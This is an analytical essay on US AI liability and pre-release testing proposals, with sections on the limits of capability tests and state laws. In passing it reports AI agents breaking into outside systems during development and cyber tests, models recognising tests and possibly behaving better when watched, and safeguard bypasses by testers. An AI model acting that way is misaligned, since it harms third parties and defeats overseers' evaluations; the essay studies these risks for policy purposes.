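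After the Hugging Face incident, Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would impose civil and criminal liability on the developers and operators of AI agents that break into computer systems (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Criminal liability is one response to the judgment-proof problem, because bankruptcy does not protect an executive from prison. But prosecutors usually have to prove what a particular person knew or intended, which is difficult when no one told the agent to attack.

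On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue when a developer's agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters most in a catastrophe, because the victims of an attack on a hospital or a bank may never have used the model or agreed to its terms. Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, are preparing more bills on liability and testing, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). A Senate draft would also impose a duty of care on frontier developers.

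The Future of Life Institute's model bill for the states addresses catastrophes most directly. It covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The Hugging Face incident would probably not have met any of these thresholds. Every frontier developer that contributed to the AI model involved would be liable for the full amount, and could then recover a fair share from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt from liability under the act, and developers could not shift the cost to them by contract.

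Neither the model bill nor the AI LEAD Act requires insurance, and summaries of the other federal proposals describe new grounds for suing or prosecuting companies, not a duty to insure. Legislators have thus taken up only liability, which doesn't need insurers' cooperation. Strict liability without compulsory insurance would still give the richest developers a strong reason to be careful. It would have the least effect on a small company with a dangerous model and few assets. If that company caused a catastrophe, its victims could win in court and collect almost nothing.

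## Mandatory pre-release testing: who tests, when, and who can stop a release

Mandatory testing would have someone outside the company look for dangerous capabilities before the public gets the model, whereas a lawsuit comes after the harm.

Testing laws can differ greatly in what they demand. Under a duty to be tested, a developer must submit its model and cooperate, but may release it whatever the results. Under a duty to pass, the developer may release the model only if it meets a standard. American carmakers, who have this kind of duty, certify that their own new cars meet federal safety standards, and the government checks some cars afterwards and can order a recall. Under a licence, the developer must wait for an official to approve the release, as makers of airliners and new drugs do.

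The difference matters most when the government does nothing. A developer that only has to have its model tested, or to certify for itself that the model passed, can then release it, but a developer that needs a licence cannot. Several American proposals instead give the government an emergency power to stop a model that the developer is otherwise free to release. Under these proposals the government has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas under licensing the developer has to show that it is safe.

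### The American designs

CAISI can already test some models before release under voluntary agreements, but it cannot delay or refuse a release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in 2024.

Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, created another voluntary route, which gives the government up to 30 days' access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The agencies had until August 1 to design the framework for access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but they have not published it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

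The oldest of the compulsory proposals is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

Two House proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs) like those in the California bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as a discussion draft in June 2026. In July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which kept the IVOs and added a power to stop a model.

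OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in the same week as the executive order, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Also in June, Anthropic (2026) called for developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and answer to the government. Its proposal would give a federal agency the aviation-style power to block models that Amodei wanted. Fines would depend on a company's revenue, according to Leodex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*.

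In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It was considerably weaker than the June proposal suggested.

| Design | Threshold | Tester | Waiting period | Power to block | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Set by agreement | CAISI | None in law | None | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified cyber tests; the NSA decides | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days, voluntary | None | None |
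| S. 2938 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Department of Energy | No fixed period | Only if the developer does not take part | At least $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act draft | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Licensed IVO | None | None; the attorney general can sue for compliance | Up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ operations; over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Licensed IVO | None | Emergency order by the Secretary of Commerce | Up to $1 million a day; up to $10 million a day, or prison, for defying an order |
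| Anthropic's June proposal | The most capable models | Independent evaluator | Testing before deployment | A government agency | Fines based on revenue |
| Anthropic's draft bill | 10²⁵ operations and a $500 million revenue test | Evaluator that registers with the Commerce Department | Periodic evaluations | A federal court, for 45 days | Contempt of court for defying an order |

### Which models the law covers

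Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years it has had $2 billion in revenue, half of it last year, and has spent $6 billion on AI. S. 2938 would cover the company because of the training compute alone. The Great American AI Act draft would require it to hire an IVO because its revenue last year exceeded $500 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would be too small to need an IVO but would have lighter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, paying an auditor to check each year that it followed the framework, and reporting serious incidents.

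Compute thresholds also go out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by two thirds a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The 10²⁵-operation threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, would still cover that model. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it, and the official in charge could not fix this because the bill allows the threshold to be raised but not lowered. S. 2938 lets the energy secretary propose any new definition, but Congress has to approve it by law.

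The executive order avoids this problem by using a capability test, but the test covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

### Notice, waiting and access

A legislature must also decide when the government first learns of a model. S. 2938 applies as soon as a company takes steps to begin a training run, which would give testers months to prepare. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to register each year, but the form covers only the company's ownership, addresses and contacts. Under the act, developers would publish a report on a new model's risks before or at release, so officials might learn of a launch at the same time as the public.

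The executive order's 30-day period ends when the developer passes the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. In a staged release like that of Mythos, officials could see the model before the selected companies did. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials wanted a 14-day period when the draft still allowed 90 days. Senator Warner's bill has a 45-day access rule.

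A developer loses much less by waiting if its rivals have to wait too. In the racing game described earlier, a compulsory wait works like a short slowdown that neither player can break. A voluntary wait, like the one in the executive order, leaves each developer with a reason to skip it.

Testers' access can range from a chat window to a full copy of the model. S. 2938 would require the most access, since the energy secretary could ask for the code, the training data and the weights. Testers who have the weights can train the safeguards away and find out what a thief could do with the model, but this also gives thieves another copy to steal.

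The House proposals would give auditors access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. The June draft let developers impose "access limitations" on auditors to protect trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act dropped those words but still allows security and confidentiality rules. Auditors would have to describe any important limit on what they saw in their reports.

### Who runs the tests

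Government testers can use classified knowledge about weapons and have no customers to please, but they answer to political superiors, as CAISI's informal reporting to the White House shows. Private auditors are less subject to the president's influence, but the companies they audit choose and pay them.

The FRONTIER Act would use licensing to control this. An applicant would submit a plan listing the tests it will use, how it will check that a developer fixes problems, and how it will keep up with new technology. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could license the applicant only after finding that it was independent of the industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

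The Under Secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models that the auditor had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous. The June draft made no exception, so an auditor could lose its licence because a developer had ignored its warnings. The July bill protects an auditor that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives auditors a reason to report every fault they find.

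The main penalty an IVO would face is losing its licence. Both House texts protect auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A careless auditor would owe the victims nothing, so liability, which puts pressure on developers, would put hardly any on their auditors.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify their own competence rather than obtain a license, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft forbids making an evaluator's pay depend on the results.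 But an evaluator that wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would assess a company's safety practices as a whole and report at least every six months, but the Act would not require it to test a new model before release. OpenAI first had concerns about Astra's cyber capability weeks before it released the model, and those weeks could have fallen between two reports. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment when risks changed, and an auditor that learned of new capabilities would have seven days to withdraw an earlier favourable finding. Both measures would help only if someone noticed the change in time.

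The audit requirement would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and the largest developers would then have a year after the first available IVO was licensed to hire one. Even if that IVO were licensed on the day the rules were finished, the requirement might not apply until about 18 months after the bill became law.

### From the report to a decision

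S. 2938 would only require developers to have their models tested. The Energy Department would give the developer a formal report on the risks, but the developer could still release a model that had done very badly. *Review* (2025), from the industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News, nevertheless calls the bill de facto regulation because it combines compulsory disclosure with fines, and expects active regulation to follow. The bill itself would require the department to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days of passage, including possible licensing requirements.

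The FRONTIER Act comes closer to requiring developers to pass an assessment. Auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that the expected benefits of its models outweighed the risk. They would send their report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would carry out any recommendations, and the auditor would then have seven days to say whether that plan was adequate. The bill sets no fine for a poor assessment, but the Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some cases.

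Such a law would make developers' own promises binding. A large developer would have to comply with its published safety framework or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. If the framework ruled out releasing a model with a certain capability, releasing it would be illegal. Anthropic's original promise to pause would have had legal force too. The developer could still rewrite its framework, within the government's minimum requirements, and release the model before publishing its reasons, which would be due within 30 days of the change.

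An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The June draft's auditing rules contained no such power. Auditors would have referred a case to the attorney general when a developer's failure to comply with those rules created an imminent risk, so a developer that had hired its auditor and filed its reports could have gone ahead with a dangerous model.

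### Appeals and missed deadlines

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would first issue a provisional order. Except in an emergency, the Secretary must give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing it. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and the developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding.

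These deadlines favour the developer. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, the Secretary has only five days left to issue a final order. If the Secretary misses day 45, the suspension ends, and the Secretary would need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order.

Except on constitutional grounds, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had issued a final one. A federal court in Washington could then set the final order aside only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it.

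Under Anthropic's draft bill, a model would stay available until the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to issue an order against it. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, Hashim reports. Under the House bill, the order comes first, and officials lose it if they run out of time.

S. 2938 sets no deadline for the testers. A developer that had handed over everything could argue that it had taken part and was free to release its model. The Energy Department could answer that taking part meant waiting for the tests to end. With fines starting at $1 million a day, few companies would want to risk releasing early. Slow testing could therefore delay a model for months, even if the department never refused its release.

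Under American drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying, unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. To sell the drug, it needs the agency's approval, however long that takes. A slow review can therefore expose a limited number of trial volunteers to risk, but it keeps the drug from being sold to the public. A legislature could treat AI similarly by letting a developer release a model to selected partners after a set period unless the regulator objects, but requiring approval before the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can undo that.

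### The power to stop a release

Without the power to block a release, testers could find that a model helps people make biological weapons and be unable to stop it from being released. The main objection is that officials might use this power to punish a company they disliked. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this. When it published its June proposal, it was fighting the Pentagon in court for blacklisting it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Hashim attributes the weakness of the October draft to Anthropic's treatment by a "capricious executive branch".

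Officials can already pressure developers in other ways, though, and a well-drafted law could limit that pressure. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who broke this rule could not enforce the restriction, and the developer could sue. But an official could avoid the rule by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as export control.

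The power is also broader than its name suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the Secretary would have to show that a material risk exists now, which is much easier than showing that a disaster is about to happen. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but a company would have no access to a court for 45 days, which is a long time if it distrusts the Secretary.

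Going to court first would prevent most abuse, but it would be slower and might be less fair. Anthropic's draft would require the judge to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. It would not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, pointed out. Suppose a 45-day halt would cost $1 billion and remove a 2% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The halt would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, more than its cost, but the draft only requires the judge to consider the $1 billion.

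The same draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino as adding that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded because he thinks a company that circulates a bill shows what it would accept.

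A compromise would let the Secretary act at once and require a judge to confirm the order within days. None of the published texts includes this provision.

### Secret criteria

The executive order keeps its tests classified, and S. 2938 also provides for classified testing. Secrecy makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them or to appear harmless. A published list of dangerous tasks might help an attacker.

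But developers cannot plan for a threshold they cannot see, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to every company. The order partly addresses the first problem: a developer may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and agencies may share their assessments with it "as appropriate". The public and rival companies still have no way to check for favouritism. A government could publish the methods and the pass mark while keeping the individual questions secret, as examination boards do.

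The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding against a model, using any relevant methods the Secretary has published. But the emergency procedure does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by publishing none. A provisional order does not require an assessment at all.

### Smaller developers and open weights

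Testing and flat fines both cost small companies proportionally more than large ones. At $1 million a day, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could break the law for a year and lose less than 1% of that revenue, while a company with $10 million would lose a year's revenue in ten days. Fines based on revenue, as in Anthropic's June proposal, would avoid this.

S. 2938 can cover small companies despite its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because it also applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold for commercial use. A startup that adapted a large open model for hospitals might have to join the Energy Department's programme and face the same minimum fine as the model's original developer. Congress could amend the bill to exempt such companies unless they weaken a model's safeguards or add a dangerous capability.

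Developers often earn little directly from open-weight models, which anyone can download, so a long wait for testing could discourage them from releasing these models. Researchers and small companies rely on such releases. But testing before release matters more for open-weight models than for any others, because developers cannot withdraw them if testers find a danger later.

S. 2938 treats publishing a model as a form of deployment. The FRONTIER Act counts the release of weights as a significant change that requires a new risk report, but the developer may publish the report and the weights together. An emergency order issued the next day would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the model could keep using it. Without a waiting period, the power to block a release loses most of its value for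 open weights.

### Use inside the company before release

S. 2938 would only partly cover a model that does harm during development, like the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would have to take part in testing from the start of training, but the ban on untested models would apply only when a model leaves the developer's custody. A company could keep using an untested model internally unless the Energy Department asked to see it.

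The FRONTIER Act goes further and would have auditors examine the risks of internal use as well as release. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of these risks every three months. Developers would have to report a loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, compared with 15 days in the June draft. The Secretary could also suspend a model that exists only on the developer's own computers. Hashim is otherwise critical of Anthropic's draft bill but considers it better than the House bill on failures of containment and on AI that automates AI research.

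Developers can object that research has no natural moment for a test. A model in training changes every day, and staff may use dozens of versions that never become products. Stopping to test each one would slow research, including safety research. A legislature could instead require tests at a few fixed points, such as before a developer gives a model internet access or lets it run experiments unsupervised, and rely on continuous monitoring in between. The internet-access test would have applied to the Hugging Face agents only if OpenAI had intended them to reach the internet, so monitoring would have mattered more.

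The revenue thresholds would also exempt some well-funded laboratories from several requirements. A laboratory that spent $15 billion on frontier models but had less than $50 million in revenue over three years would not count even as a "large" developer under the FRONTIER Act. It would not need a safety framework, an audit or quarterly summaries, and if it never released a model, it would not need a risk report either. The Secretary could still suspend its work in an emergency, but might not know about the emergency until the laboratory reported an incident.

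## What pre-release tests can establish and whether governments can run them

A law that requires testing is useful only if testers can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Testers can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that it lacks one is much harder and takes time and specialists that the American government mostly does not have.

### What a capability test measures

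A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that resembles part of a real attack. Testers may ask it to break into a simulated computer network, or compare how well beginners plan a laboratory procedure with and without its help. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of chemistry tests it built with CAISI to help agencies judge a model's risk, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

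A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do it, but one that fails may also have the ability if the testers didn't bring it out. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos Preview attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the model finished in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, a single attempt would have had a 70% chance of failing, and five attempts would have had a 17% chance of all failing.

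The test set-up affects the result, as well as the number of attempts. A model may do much better with different instructions, more computing time or better software for using tools. IFP, a Washington think tank that has estimated what CAISI needs, points out that finding a model's full ability takes experiments with many set-ups. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn why it failed, because sometimes the question itself is faulty.

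High scores can also mislead. A model may score well because the simulated network it attacks has no staff watching for intruders, or because its training data included the answers to a public test. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro combined nine widely used public benchmarks with PortBench, an internal test of moving software tools from one programming language to another, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. That mixture is good for comparing Chinese and American models but less useful for deciding whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, since most of the tests measure general skill.

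### Safeguards and conduct

Testing a model's capabilities without safeguards shows what it could do for someone who had defeated them, but not whether an ordinary user could defeat them. In a comparison CAISI published in September 2025, testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, and DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

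AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The safeguards against biological misuse took about ten minutes to bypass in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. A regulator therefore learns more from how long an expert needed than from a pass or fail. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the test of what it can do matters most, because users can remove the safeguards.

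Testers also examine a model's conduct to see whether it does harm that nobody asked for. AISI found an example during a cyber test in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests.

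AISI saw misconduct in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, but with so few runs the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. Rare misconduct is even harder to find. If AISI had seen none in 43 runs, the true rate could still have been as high as 7%, which would mean many incidents in a model that businesses run millions of times.

Models can also often recognise a test. In a 2025 experiment by Joe Needham and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one record of a test and one of real use, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is.

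### What a pass or a failure is worth

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also wrongly fails 10% of safe models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test catches 40 and misses 10. Of the 950 safe models, 95 fail and 855 pass.

Of the 1,000 models, 865 pass, and 10 of those are dangerous, so a pass lowers the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 1.2%. The other 135 fail, but only 40 of those, or about 30%, are dangerous.

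| Share of dangerous models caught | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 40% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row the test catches dangerous models no more often than it fails safe ones, so the result carries no information.

A regulator's response when a model passes a test should depend on the test's detection rate. Suppose a dangerous model causes $50 billion of damage on average if released, and a more thorough test would catch every dangerous model but cost $1 billion in delay. If the first test's detection rate is 80%, the extra test would prevent about $0.6 billion of expected damage per model, so the regulator should accept the pass. At 40%, it would prevent $1.7 billion, so the regulator should order it. If no better test exists, the regulator can use precautions that don't depend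 on the result, such as limiting the first release to a few vetted customers and monitoring how they use the model.

A model that fails a test should usually be tested again. If the two tests' errors were independent, a model that failed both would have a 77% chance of being dangerous, compared with 30% after one failure. That would be a much better basis for blocking a release. But two teams that use the same methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second team should use different methods.

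No regulator knows these rates for real models. Evaluators can hide a known ability in a model and see whether another team finds it, but a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in training. The share of dangerous models will probably also rise as models improve. If it reached 20%, a model that passed the test with 80% detection would still have a 5.3% chance of being dangerous, slightly higher than the chance for an untested model when the share was 5%.

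### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 15, 2026. METR reviewed two parts of the argument, one of which covered whether the models might cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that this risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the training.

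They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The finding matters for testing laws because an argument based on limited capability gets weaker with each new model, so a regulator would have to ask for a different kind of evidence just as the danger grew.

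In November METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on AI that automates AI research, this time with extensive access to confidential data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Greater access therefore did not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold, and a law that attached duties to such a threshold would need an official to decide the doubtful cases.

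METR has also relied on evidence that no tester can have before release. When it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident.

### Harm during development and testing

Tests at release miss models that a company uses only internally, like the OpenAI prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July was also used only internally, and Anthropic covered it in its August report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, specifically examined the risk from AI agents that the companies used themselves.

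Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests, all built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

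Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. The search missed some records, and staff found the fourth case only in August, while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious.

How much such incidents reveal about a model is debatable. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the configuration error explained them better than misaligned goals in its models did, but later retreated from that position. The configuration error explains how the models got onto the internet, but not why they carried on once online. Compulsory testing would mean many more exercises with the safeguards off, so a testing law should also set standards for isolating the test environment.

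### Money, people and computers

CAISI has a regular budget of $10 million and a federal loan of $10 million spread over two years. IFP puts its total funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, or roughly $80 million to $90 million.

| Budget | Per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026, without and with the loan | $10 million; about $15 million |
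| House bill that would put CAISI into law | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal CAISI | $26 million |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a fully equipped CAISI | $84 million |
| UK institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | $100 million |

The $100 million in the House draft would pay for writing standards and overseeing private auditors as well as for testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The draft's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had estimated that CAISI needed close to that amount (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). But the narrower bill that the House Science Committee advanced in June provides only $20 million (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). According to Transformer, a House rule prevented members from exceeding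 a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)), so the obstacle is not simply opposition from the administration.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so CAISI's regular budget would pay for at most 28 of them, with nothing left for computers. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, though CAISI has some excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research on OpenAI's models. For computing, IFP allows 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $6 million a year for a fully equipped CAISI. That could run short if the computing time needed to measure what models can do keeps growing.

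IFP also expects each set of tests CAISI builds to last many years. That seems optimistic for hacking tests. Before April 2025 no model could do AISI's expert-level tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.

The larger British institute, AISI, seems to have found more weaknesses than CAISI. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This evidence is imperfect, because CAISI may have reported its findings privately. CAISI stopped publishing in June, according to Transformer, and in a letter that month the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports of the halt with two White House officials.

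CAISI also oversees TRAINS, a task force with experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. But Khan warns that the government does not yet have the workable security clearances and data-sharing arrangements it needs to use its classified knowledge in testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's June order the NSA both sets and applies the standard for cyber capability, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money.

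### If testing became compulsory tomorrow

Evaluations have no standard length. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Between April and early September 2026, OpenAI alone released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

If five developers each released a new frontier model every three months, CAISI would have 20 models to test each year. At 30 days each, the limit in Trump's June order, this would mean 600 days of testing a year. CAISI would therefore need at least two full teams for each kind of danger, and more whenever several companies released models in the same month. Retests, Chinese models and models that companies use internally would add to the work. CAISI and its predecessor completed their first 40 or so evaluations in about two and a half years, or roughly 16 a year, so 20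 a year would not be much faster. But those evaluations included comparisons of models already on the market, and the results had no legal consequences.

The quality of the tests would probably fall before their number did. CAISI could run existing benchmarks on 20 models a year, but it has too few specialists to spend weeks on each one trying different tools and instructions, reading the records and attacking the safeguards. An official reading the results might not notice that a test had been hurried. In the example above, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 40% would nearly triple the chance that a model that passes is dangerous.

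OpenAI's June blueprint would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory but let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan concludes that such a requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to evaluate their models. If the law instead made developers wait for CAISI to finish, a queue would form, and officials would come under pressure to shorten the tests.

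More money would take time to help, because CAISI would have to compete with AI companies for staff and then get them security clearances. Khan finds no agreed way to measure the danger from loss of control or from AI that improves itself, so CAISI would have to develop those tests while companies waited for results. Congress could start with cyber, biological and chemical tests, where methods are further along, and let CAISI borrow staff from the national laboratories and research centres. Khan suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to cover, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private auditors.

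## What governments have adopted and what has stalled

By early December 2026, no American law required a developer to let outsiders test a frontier model before release. Three states had passed frontier AI laws, but only California's was in force. The federal government had held back models made by two developers without a new law, and Congress had passed none of its bills on liability, auditing or testing. The European Union and China already had mandatory rules, though China's mainly address other dangers.

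### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI regulation bill on July 6, 2026, and used the occasion to criticise Congress and the president for not passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

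The three laws are nearly the same. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their definitions of catastrophic risk use the same thresholds of death and damage as the FRONTIER Act. To count, an incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) set out the main differences.

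| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Developer publishes | Safety framework; a report on each new model | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
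| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |

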